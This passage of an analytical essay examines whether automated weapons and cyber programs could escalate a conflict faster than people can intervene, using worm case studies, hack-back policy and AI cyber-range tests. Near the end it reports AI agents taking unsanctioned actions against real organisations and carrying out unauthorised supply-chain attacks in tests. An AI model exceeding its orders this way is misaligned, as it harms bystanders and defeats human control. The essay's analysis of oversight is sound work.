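Lindsay is explaining why whole wars drag on, but an automated exchange could be over before any of the organisational trouble began. He also accepts that automation works for narrow, well-defined tasks, and shooting at whatever is flying towards a ship is one of those. Parnas's warning about software that nobody can test gives a careful government a reason not to rely on it, but a hurried government might field it anyway. Lindsay was writing in 2023, when it was easier to treat AI as a tool for prediction alone. AI systems now plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, which weakens the claim that judgement has to stay with people, though it does little to supply the missing data about future wars.

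### What travel time does not limit

Travel time slows successive replies, but it doesn't limit the size of the first salvo. A thousand missiles launched together from 200 km away arrive in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, just as a single missile would. In the earlier example, an automated exchange that doubled at each step needed 2.4 hours to build up to a salvo that size.

Militaries already have good reasons to open a war with a large attack. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that American planners expect China to begin a war over Taiwan with massive salvos against US air bases, to crater the runways and hit aircraft before they could take off. He thinks AI will make such attacks larger, with perhaps thousands of drones and missiles arriving at once and adjusting to the defence as they approach.

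That adds to the pressure to use weapons before losing them. The Congressional Research Service warns that hypersonic gliders could make each side believe it has to strike first, and fast, even if neither had planned to. Fear of losing the missiles raises the gain in the arithmetic above. Under a rule of firing everything in the magazine in response to one incoming missile, the gain is a hundred or more, and a single reply is enough to turn an accident into a major attack.

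Scharre also concedes that machines could quickly do irreversible damage, and that a government that has lost many people may not believe the attack was an accident, or may not care. Having 14 minutes before the next salvo lands helps much less if the first one has already killed several thousand people.

The formula also ends each cycle when the reply lands, but a military can fire again before anything lands. Suppose the two sides are 1,500 km apart, have Mach 5 missiles that fly for about 15 minutes, and can each detect the other's launches within a minute. If computers answer every launch with a larger one, the two sides could exchange about 15 rounds of launches before the first missile hit anything, though both would probably run out of missiles well before then.

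A rapid exchange of launches requires sensors that can see a launch from far away. The Congressional Research Service says the United States would probably detect the booster rocket of a hypersonic glider, though it could not predict where the glider was going. Low-flying cruise missiles are much harder to see. Because of the Earth's curve, a radar on a 20-metre mast can spot a missile flying at 30 metres only from about 40 km, a distance a subsonic missile covers in under three minutes. Unless an aircraft or satellite sees the missile earlier, the defender detects it more than ten minutes after launch, instead of after the 60 seconds in the example. Cruise missiles therefore make rapid exchanges of launches harder, but they also give people at the target less warning.

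A side that has fired missiles can still redirect them during the flight if they can receive new commands. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* explains that operators can redirect recent versions by satellite, to one of 15 stored targets or to any other coordinates. In principle, they could send a missile fired by mistake into the open sea. But BrahMos Aerospace advertises its missile as "Fire and Forget", and nobody can call back an ICBM. So the minutes Tousley was counting on help most when operators keep a link to the weapon, and militaries have reasons to give up that link.

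### Why better AI does not make missiles much faster

Computers have become many thousands of times faster since the 1970s, but weapons have not. The U.S. Navy's *Destroyers* lists the USS Spruance, which entered service in 1975, at "in excess of 30 knots", the same official figure as today's Arleigh Burkes. The Mark 48 torpedo dates from 1972, the Minuteman III from 1970 and the Tomahawk from 1984, and newer versions of the Tomahawk are still subsonic. Official speeds can hide some improvement, but far less than there has been in computing.

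Ships and missiles are hard to speed up for physical reasons. The power a ship needs rises at least with the cube of its speed, so a destroyer that uses 100,000 horsepower to make 30 knots would need about 800,000 to make 60. Missiles heat up as they fly through the atmosphere, and the Congressional Budget Office calls this heat the main remaining obstacle for hypersonic missiles, whose electronics and materials have to survive sustained temperatures as high as 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit. *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, a technical study, finds that hydrocarbon fuels also limit hypersonic cruise missiles to the low end of hypersonic speeds, so they take longer to arrive than gliders do.

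ICBMs avoid most of the heat by flying above the atmosphere, but they have little speed left to gain. A Minuteman III already reaches about 85% of the speed of a satellite in low orbit, and a much faster missile would tend to stay in space instead of coming down on its target. A flatter path can save some minutes. Hypersonic gliders have the advantage of being able to manoeuvre, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they are no faster than ordinary ballistic warheads.

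AI could help engineers find better materials, engines and shapes. Scharre expects these gains to be incremental, as they have been in aircraft propulsion. AI research tools have improved quickly since he said so, and faster invention is quite possible. But engineers would still have to build and test the missiles. The Congressional Budget Office expects hypersonic missiles to need extensive flight testing, and failed tests had already delayed them. Even if engineers doubled the speed of the subsonic missile in the 200 km example, the automated cycle would fall from 860 seconds to 460, still over seven minutes.

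A military can shorten the cycle with existing technology by buying fast missiles or moving its weapons closer to the enemy. At very short range, or with lasers, the travel time almost disappears. Tousley himself made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where nothing heavy has to cross the distance. He told Scharre that a bad event there can happen in milliseconds.

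## The view that cyber conflict has no such limit

Tousley's exception for computer networks follows from the same reasoning as his point about missiles. When an attack arrives almost at once, the decision can take up nearly all the time involved. Scharre makes the same exception and calls a flash cyberwar "a real possibility". In such a war, automated attack and defence programs on two countries' networks would escalate the conflict before anyone could step in.

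Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute raises a similar worry in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017). She describes a "flash conflict" between competing AI systems, which could begin in weapons themselves or in the software that supports them. She adds that someone could deliberately trigger one with a cyber operation.

### A response cycle of about one second

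Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal crosses 10,000 km, a little more than the distance from San Francisco to Beijing, in about 0.05 seconds. This travel time is the *D*/*v* term in the response-cycle formula, *T* = *s* + *d* + *D*/*v*.

Suppose a defender's software takes one second to detect an attack, and officers then take 300 seconds to decide on a reply, as they did in the missile example. The cycle lasts about 301 seconds. If a program makes the decision in 0.1 seconds, the cycle falls to 1.15 seconds, about 260 times faster. Ten minutes allows about two cycles when people decide, or about 520 when the program does.

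| | Missile over 200 km | Signal over 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 60 s | 1 s |
| Decision by people | 300 s | 300 s |
| Travel | 800 s | 0.05 s |
| Full cycle, people deciding | 1,160 s | 301 s |
| Full cycle, program deciding | 860 s | 1.15 s |
| Thousandfold growth at a gain of 2, people deciding | 3.2 hours | 50 minutes |
| Thousandfold growth at a gain of 2, program deciding | 2.4 hours | 12 seconds |

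Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The human decision takes about a quarter of the missile cycle but 99.7% of the network cycle, so automating it can shorten the missile cycle by at most about a quarter but can eliminate almost all of the network cycle.

With so many cycles available, the gain needs to be only slightly above 1. Suppose each side's program answers an attack with 5% more force than it received, measured by the number of computers it hits or the traffic it sends. The force then grows a thousandfold in about 142 cycles. That would take nearly 12 hours if people made the decisions, and somebody would surely notice, but it takes under three minutes if programs make them.

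Real networks are somewhat slower than this because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay. But doubling the travel time only lengthens the automated cycle to 1.2 seconds. Many break-ins also need a series of messages back and forth. If an attack needs 20 round trips, the cycle grows to about three seconds, which still allows nearly 200 cycles in ten minutes.

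The one-second figure for sensing matters much more, because sensing takes up 87% of the cycle once a program makes the decisions. One second is plausible for a flood of junk traffic, which is obvious when it arrives. But if an intruder goes unnoticed for a month, the cycle lasts at least a month, however fast the reply. The argument for a flash cyberwar therefore applies only to attacks that software can recognise immediately.

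### Software that copies itself

The two destroyers in the missile example ran out of missiles in under two hours. An attacker using software doesn't need to resupply. Vignard points out that anyone can copy software countless times at minimal cost and send it anywhere in the world almost instantly. The copies can also act in thousands of places at once.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how fast malicious code can spread. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and Slammer did so through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected at least 75,000 computers. It reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same researchers say that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at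 first.

Slammer spread fast because it was tiny and sent out copies without waiting for replies. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet. At first, an infected computer sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second to random internet addresses. About 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so roughly one copy in 57,000 found a new victim. Each infected computer therefore found one about every 14 seconds. Since new victims immediately began sending copies too, the number of infected computers should have doubled about every ten seconds, close to what the researchers measured.

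The 2001 worm Code Red had to open a connection to each address before it could send itself, and it spent most of its time waiting for replies. The number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, infections would grow from one machine to 75,000 in about ten hours, compared with two minutes and 18 seconds at Slammer's early rate.

In practice Slammer took longer, because its own traffic congested the network. After about three minutes it was probing 55 million addresses a second, and many network links could carry no more. So software does run into limits of supply, namely network capacity and the number of machines left to infect, but Slammer reached those limits before people could intervene. Many sites began to block its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

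Slammer contained no code meant to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and disrupted data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

In a more recent case, which involved no attacker, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

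In both cases, as in Knight Capital's, no opponent retaliated. They are good evidence that damage on networks can happen faster than people can stop it, but we can learn little from them about whether two countries' programs would provoke each other.

Designers can try to limit copying, but the limits have to be strict. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium enrichment equipment in Iran, came to light in 2010. According to Scharre, each copy could spread by USB drive to only three other machines and was set to erase itself on 24 June 2012. The worm still infected more than 100,000 computers. A limit of three new infections per copy allows a gain of 3, which is enough in principle to pass 100,000 machines in eleven generations. To make the worm die out, its designers would have had to keep the average number of new infections per copy below one.

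Attack software may be free to copy, but the flaws it exploits cost money. A "zero-day" is a flaw still unknown to the software's developers, and Scharre reports black-market prices of up to $100,000. Vignard writes that a zero-day becomes worthless once somebody announces, discovers or uses it. If that were strictly true, each side would use up its stock of flaws as a ship uses up its missiles, and no country could keep going for 520 cycles.

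But attackers can keep using a flaw until people repair the machines that have it. Microsoft had issued a patch, software that closes the flaw, before Slammer struck. Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, testified in 2015 that the Pentagon had 15,000 separate networks and that patching them by hand took months. An attacker could use one good flaw for hundreds of attacks in a ten-minute exchange.

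### Automated hacking back

Alexander wanted to automate patching and take people out of the loop. That kind of automation shouldn't start a flash cyberwar, because a program that patches its own network or blocks hostile traffic at the border gives the other side nothing to retaliate against. Faster patching could even slow an exchange by leaving fewer machines vulnerable to each attack.

An escalating exchange needs programs that hit back. Hacking back means answering a cyberattack by attacking the computers it appears to come from. If a program did this without asking anyone, it would have to go through these steps:

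1. **Detection.** The program decides that some traffic is hostile. It may be wrong, and then its own reply becomes the first real attack.
2. **Attribution.** It works out where the attack came from. The address on a packet can be false, like the return address on an envelope, especially when the attack needs no answer. Even a genuine address only identifies a machine, not the person controlling it.
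3. **Counterattack.** It breaks into those machines, floods them with traffic or shuts them down.
4. **Third parties.** Some of the machines belong to people who had no idea that an attacker was using them. If they are in another country with a similar program, that program detects a real attack and starts again at step 1.

Attackers regularly use hijacked computers. In 2007, after Estonia decided to move a Soviet war memorial, more than a million such computers around the world flooded Estonian websites with requests. Banks, cash machines and news outlets stopped working. An automatic system that struck back at every source would have attacked computers in many countries that had no quarrel with Estonia.

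Automatic retaliation against Slammer would have been an even worse mistake. About 43% of the infected machines that Moore and colleagues recorded were in the United States, 12% in South Korea and 6% in China. A program that struck back at every machine sending Slammer would have attacked computers in all three countries within minutes, although no government is known to have released the worm.

Attribution is often the slowest step when people do it. Estonia blamed Russia for the 2007 cyberattacks, and Russia denied it. According to Scharre, a Russian parliamentary official confirmed two years later that a government-backed group had carried them out. A program can attribute an attack in a fraction of a second only if it identifies the address the attack came from, rather than who was responsible.

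Automation is safer when people choose the target first. When the FBI took over Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, it redirected the infected machines to its own servers, which automatically sent them a command to stop. Scharre distinguishes this from letting a program decide whether to attack. But human planning doesn't remove the risk to bystanders. Microsoft's operation against another such network, Citadel, drew criticism in 2013 for harming innocent third parties, according to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026).

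### The warnings from Lin, Work and Snowden

Scharre reports that Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, warned at the United Nations in 2015 that "autonomous cyber weapons could automatically escalate a conflict". In *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, his testimony to diplomats in Geneva that April, Lin (2015) argued that cyberweapons escape human control more clearly than armed robots do. He said they often attack by themselves, spread indiscriminately, can cause physical harm and cannot be stopped.

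The last of these is too strong as a general rule. Stuxnet had an expiry date, and network operators blocked Slammer's traffic, though too late to save most of the machines. But Lin also noticed a gap in the diplomacy. At a UN side event that October, he pointed out that people discussing autonomous weapons talked a great deal about "meaningful human control", while people discussing cybersecurity did not, according to UNODA's *Side Event on Cyber and Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

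The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons had the same gap, because it exempted cyber operations. Scharre says this was for bureaucratic reasons, since a policy on autonomous weapons was hard enough to agree on and adding cyber would probably have meant getting no policy.

Robert Work was willing to let a machine launch a cyber counterattack. He compared it to the automatic mode of Aegis, the system that defends American warships against missiles. He thought automation was acceptable in such defensive cases because everyone coming at you is an enemy.

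But he also told Scharre that a machine under attack might strike back and disable an industrial control system or bring down an aircraft. People would have decided in advance to let the machine counterattack, but nobody would have decided to bring down that aircraft.

Work's example shows a weakness in his comparison. Destroying a missile flying at a ship ends the threat, but a computer sending hostile traffic may also be running part of an airport, and its owner may be another victim. The defender can't assume that every computer attacking it belongs to an enemy, and the faster it responds, the less it can check. Tousley was more cautious and saw a role for autonomy only in cyber defence.

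Work thought automatic safeguards and human oversight could keep the risk manageable, and he called the human "the ultimate circuit breaker". Scharre replies that in a flash cyberwar human oversight would be an illusion of safety. The worked example supports him, since about 260 automated cycles would pass while a supervisor took five minutes to decide. Work's automatic safeguards look more promising. A program limited to one counterattack an hour without permission would give its supervisors an hour to step in before the next one, though it would leave the network's owner exposed to a faster enemy.

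In August 2014, Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of the agency's secrets, suggested to the magazine Wired that the United States might be building an automated cyberwarfare program called MonsterMind. It would constantly watch for the start of foreign cyberattacks and could fire back without human involvement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*.

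Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes Snowden's worry that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from, so the United States might end up shooting back at a Russian hospital. A third country could also start a fight between two others just by forging an attack that one side's program would detect and retaliate against.

The evidence for MonsterMind is thin, however. It rests on Snowden's account, and reporters differed in how confidently they described the strike-back function. Zetter (2014), also writing for Wired, said that the system would neutralise attacks automatically and "could" also launch retaliatory strikes, but that details were scant. Vignard was similarly careful and treated the whole account as an allegation. None of these reports establishes that the NSA ever let a program retaliate by itself.

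### What governments now authorise

Governments have become more willing to attack the computers behind cyberattacks. Two recent programmes, in Japan and the United States, keep people in the loop.

On 1 October 2026, Japan began allowing its police and armed forces to break into hostile servers to stop attacks before they do damage. An independent commission gives final permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program*, instead describes the commission's job as assessing whether the government acted appropriately. The difference matters for speed, since reviewing an operation afterwards doesn't delay it. Even so, the government discusses each case, at the National Security Council if necessary, according to The Straits Times.

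US President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August 2026 that lets selected private companies attack foreign criminal hackers on the government's behalf. Volz reports in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* that no administration had publicly endorsed the idea before, partly because officials feared it would provoke more conflict. The companies can destroy data and systems as well as spy on them. But the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each package of operations in writing beforehand, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations* (2026).

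These approvals keep the response cycle long. If an approval takes a day, the cycle is about 75,000 times as long as the automated one in the worked example. Such operations are far too slow for a flash war.

They could still cause the ordinary kind of escalation. The American programme excludes groups that a foreign government directs, but it presumes a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks* points out that the programme therefore covers many Russia-based ransomware gangs that the state tolerates but does not formally control. These gangs lock victims' files and demand payment. Moscow might not accept the distinction if an American company destroyed servers in Russia.

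The approval rules might also be less firm than they look. Mondaq says the government cannot approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that amount to an armed attack. Tom's Hardware agrees that the programme's two directors cannot approve such operations, but says that the memorandum does not ban them and that a classified annex covers who can approve them. Public rules for police and companies also reveal little about what military and intelligence agencies have programmed their own systems to do.

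No automated exchange of cyberattacks between states is publicly known. In 2018, Scharre knew of no public example of even automated hacking back, in which only one side needs to act automatically. He added that cyberwar is too secretive for anyone to be certain that something has not happened.

The closest thing to a public trial of autonomous cyber conflict was DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven programs searched one another's software for flaws and tried to exploit them while patching their own. The programs ran on a network cut off from the internet and, as Vignard describes, had to find and fix flaws within seconds instead of the usual months. The contest showed that programs could attack and defend at the same time without human help. But DARPA awarded points for finding a way into an opponent's system, and a program gained nothing by answering an attack with a bigger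 one.

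## The view that cyber conflict is slower and milder than its speed suggests

The one-second response cycle depends on a program being able to launch a damaging attack at a moment's notice, and on each side answering with at least as much force as it received. Researchers who study real cyber operations dispute both assumptions. They argue that a serious attack takes weeks or months to prepare, even if the final step is fast, and that governments usually answer cyberattacks weakly or not at all, which would put the gain below 1 and let exchanges die out. Either claim would rule out a flash cyberwar if it also held for automated systems.

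### Why serious attacks take so long to prepare

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) treats hacking as a form of subversion, closer to spying than to bombing. Attackers secretly get into someone else's system and turn it against its owner. They have to find a weakness, learn how the system works and stay hidden throughout, because a victim who notices them can shut them out.

Maschmeyer argues that attackers have to trade off three things:

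- Speed: how long the operation takes from its start until it has an effect.
- Intensity: how badly it hurts each target, and how many targets it hits.
- Control: how far the attacker commands the system and the consequences.

A cyberattacker who gains speed, damage or control tends to lose some of the other two. An attacker in a hurry makes mistakes, and one who wants to do more damage must get deeper into more systems, which raises the risk of discovery. Stuxnet caused physical damage under careful control, but it took five years to develop.

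Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. Conditions favoured the attackers because they knew the language, much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions.

| Operation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed, but staff restored them from backups within 20 hours |
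| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Engineers ended the blackout within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data, well beyond the intended targets |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Minor disruption that stayed under control |

The hackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout spent 19 months preparing it. They first approached the power companies in May 2014, took about five months to reach the control systems, and then needed another fourteen to learn how to operate the equipment. Staff ended the blackout by switching to manual control. The energy lost was about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption.

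Maschmeyer credits only NotPetya, of the five, with a significant effect on the balance of power. It fits his theory, because the attackers gained speed and intensity by giving up control. But it isn't very reassuring about escalation, because he set out to explain why cyber operations are a poor way for governments to get what they want. An attack that spreads out of control may be useless to the government that launched it and still provoke every country it hits. According to a review in Lawfare, his later book finds that cyber operations sometimes carry more risk of escalation than older kinds of subversion.

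Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict, objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations tend to work less well the more urgent and important the goal. If he is right, they are least useful in a sudden crisis, when a flash war would be most likely.

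*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) gives practical reasons why a government might have nothing suitable to retaliate with. The same bomb can destroy a hangar or a factory, but malware may work on only one version of one program. A government also needs access to the right target, and can lose that access whenever the victim installs an update. Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that his organisation's tools "rarely last 6 months". A government caught by surprise would have to attack whatever it could already reach, often something less important.

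### Preparing before the crisis

Governments can do much of this preparation in peacetime. Because it takes a long time, it limits how many attacks a country has ready, much as a ship carries a limited number of missiles, but the attacks can still be fast.

Suppose two countries have each secretly broken into 100 of the other's networks, and their programs answer every attack by disabling twice as many networks as they lost. The attacks hit 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 networks. At 1.15 seconds a round, the seven rounds take eight seconds and disable 127 networks. The next reply calls for 128, but the country due to make it has access to only 58 more. It would have to break into more networks before replying, so a long pause would follow the very fast battle.

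To keep 100 break-ins ready, the country would have to replace about 200 a year, or four a week, if each lasted six months. At the pace of the Ukrainian operations, that would have been hard to do against power grids and other well-protected targets. Crude attacks, such as the floods of junk traffic against Estonia, need far less preparation but tend to do less lasting damage.

The slow work of preparing a cyberattack may raise tension before the attack itself begins. Buchanan and Cunningham, in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), examine this preparation as a possible source of escalation in a crisis between the United States and China. A defender who finds an intruder in a power company's network can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or getting ready to cut the power.

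### What AI has done to preparation time

The Ukrainian operations depended on skilled people working for months. AI agents can now do some of this work in hours. Scharre has remarked that AI models lacked the skill for adaptive malware, which is malicious software that finds its own way past defences. That remark is out of date, at least for simulated networks.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The network was small and had no active defenders.

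AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional research company. It had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

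GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

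Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that limit the public models' help with cyberattacks.
- The network ran automatic security software, but no person or AI was responding to the intrusion.
- A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though they had no login credentials.
- The network was small, had no real users or cloud services, and ran without some standard Windows protections.

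However, the models received only a goal and no human help, and AISI thinks bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

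Other tests show rapid progress with limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

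In the example with 100 break-ins each, the country that ran out was 70 networks short. If those networks were as easy to break into as Zero Energy, 70 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra could work on them at once. About half would finish within 15.4 hours, and the whole effort would cost roughly $12,000. The pause between the fast battle and the next reply would then shrink from months to about a day.

A day is still long enough for people to step in. If every reply needed a new break-in, ten replies would take more than six days at the median speed, or a little over two days at the speed of the fastest run. In the automated missile exchange over 200 km, ten replies took 2.4 hours. So a cyber exchange without prepared access would be slower than one with subsonic missiles.

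The newer Astra model was about 2.8 times as fast as the older one. About seven more improvements of that size would bring the median below one minute. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, and some steps may be hard to speed up, but there is no limit comparable to a missile's travel time that would keep the minimum at hours.

Shorter preparation also eases Maschmeyer's trade-off. Attackers who need 15 hours instead of 19 months don't have to stay hidden for as long, so they can be much less careful.

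### What attackers are doing outside the laboratory

Human intruders could already do parts of an attack very quickly. In CrowdStrike's 2025 threat report, criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another on the same network, and the fastest took 51 seconds. But these times leave out choosing the target, getting in and working out how to do serious damage.

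AI is speeding up the rest. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers combine automated tools with cheap, freely available models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the weaknesses they exploit are not new, but software may now find in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It also said good ordinary security would stop nearly everything it had seen.

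The current tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect. For now this supports the sceptics, because an alert defender has a good chance of interrupting an attack that takes hours. But the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. Many organisations are also not alert, and the companies and utilities caught in a conflict between states would not all have good security.

Most cyberattacks are still far from acts of war. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, just before this rise. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant.

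The claim about preparation is therefore weaker than when Maschmeyer made it. For ordinary company networks, "weeks or months" now looks too long. The claim still holds for attacks on well-defended or unusual systems, such as power grid control rooms, where nobody has publicly shown an AI agent doing in hours what took the Russian hackers 19 months.

### Why governments have answered cyberattacks mildly

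The other claim, that the gain is below 1, is based on how governments have behaved. Brandon Valeriano and colleagues surveyed cyber incidents and responses between 2000 and 2014 and, according to Borghard and Lonergan, found that rival states tended to respond only to the less serious incidents. The responses were usually tit for tat, within one step of the original incident in severity.

Borghard and Lonergan knew of only two cases in which a state had used military force in response to hacking: the American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither response widened the conflict, but the opponents were not states that could have hit back hard. Governments may also have responded in secret at times, so the public record could make them look more restrained than they were.

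Cyberattacks may provoke less retaliation because they do less damage, but people also seem to care about how an attack is carried out. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in 2019 with survey experiments that compared Americans' reactions to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. The Hoover Institution (2020) lists this work among the evidence for a "cyber threshold", a line that people see between cyber operations and heavier kinds of conflict.

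War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, describes simulations in which players, including national security professionals, also rarely escalated over cyberattacks alone. It suggests that secrecy helps prevent escalation, because politicians can hide the damage for a while and avoid public pressure to respond.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports more mixed results from a larger war game, in which 580 players dealt with a crisis where cyber operations could affect nuclear weapons. Fear of being hacked did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage them to delegate or automate decisions. People may therefore show restraint in one crisis and still choose to remove themselves from decisions in the next.

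### When the calm might end

Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. In fairly peaceful times, they can relieve tension by letting a government act against a rival without shooting at anyone. In an acute crisis, they could push both sides to act early, before either loses access to the other's networks or has its own systems disabled. American intelligence and military leaders similarly warned Congress in 2017 that both sides would have an incentive to strike first.

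If this is right, the gain varies with conditions. It could be 0.3 in an ordinary year and 2 in the week when two countries expect a war. An essay in War on the Rocks sorts the arguments about cyber escalation into "amplifiers" and "dampeners". According to the essay, the doubters are right about why cyber conflict has not yet turned into conventional war. But a dampener that depends on peaceful conditions could disappear when those conditions end.

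There is little evidence about how cyber operations would unfold in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* reported that there had been no such case when it was written. Such crises also put leaders under time pressure, which makes automation more attractive.

### Whether programs would show the same restraint

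If officials answer three in ten cyberattacks, matching the force of each attack they answer, their average gain (the force returned per unit received) is 0.3. The chance of ten replies in a row is about six in a million. A program that answers every attack with matching force raises the gain to 1, although no single reply is harsher than before. If the program also makes each reply even slightly stronger than the attack, the gain exceeds 1 and the exchange escalates with each reply.

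Much of the restraint in the record probably comes from governments choosing not to respond, and a program that always retaliates removes that choice. Replies within one step of the original attack in severity are harmless when they come months apart and officials can decide to stop. They would be much less reassuring at 50 rounds of retaliation a minute, because some may have been slightly stronger than the attacks that provoked them.

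Cyber conflict has been calm partly because attackers need access and much malware works on only a narrow range of targets. Those limits would apply to autonomous programs too. People have also held back because they had voters to reassure and feared a third world war. Those reasons don't affect a program, which will hold back only if its designers or its training make it do so.

Governments that have been cautious for 25 years would presumably want cautious programs, and they could write rules that make each response much weaker than the attack that prompted it. This is the best argument that human restraint would survive automation. It assumes that governments write such rules before a crisis and keep them in place during one.

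It also assumes that the systems follow the rules. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI also found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through the software or suppliers it relies on. The agents in these tests were not defending a country's networks, so the results don't show how often a military system would exceed its orders, but they make it unwise to assume that an instruction to hold back is enough.

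Immature defences may prevent the problem for now. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough. Governments are less likely to let a system retaliate on its own when they don't yet trust it to defend, though this reluctance will weaken if the systems improve.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

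The most useful measure of preparation time would be how long it takes to go from an order to serious damage on an unfamiliar network with defenders who respond. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of its next test network and to start models both outside and inside it. Adding active defenders would make the results more informative about a conflict between states. If attacks still took many hours, that would support the sceptics, while a median of a few minutes would refute them for that kind of network.

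Measuring the gain, or the size of each reply relative to the attack it answers, needs a different experiment. Two teams could each build an automated defence that is allowed to hit back, without seeing the other's rules, and run the two against each other thousands of times on a closed network. Some runs should include forged attacks and bystanders' computers, and some should begin in a simulated crisis. Human officials could play the same scenarios for comparison. If the programs' replies nearly always shrank, even in the runs that began in a crisis, the record of human restraint would look like a fair guide to automated conflict. It would look like a poor guide if the programs' replies often grew while the officials' replies shrank.

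Such an experiment would still use invented rules. The rules that matter are the ones armed forces have actually programmed, and governments keep those secret. They include how large an attack must be to trigger a reply, how large the reply can be and whether anything stops it from repeating.

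## Where distance gives little or no time

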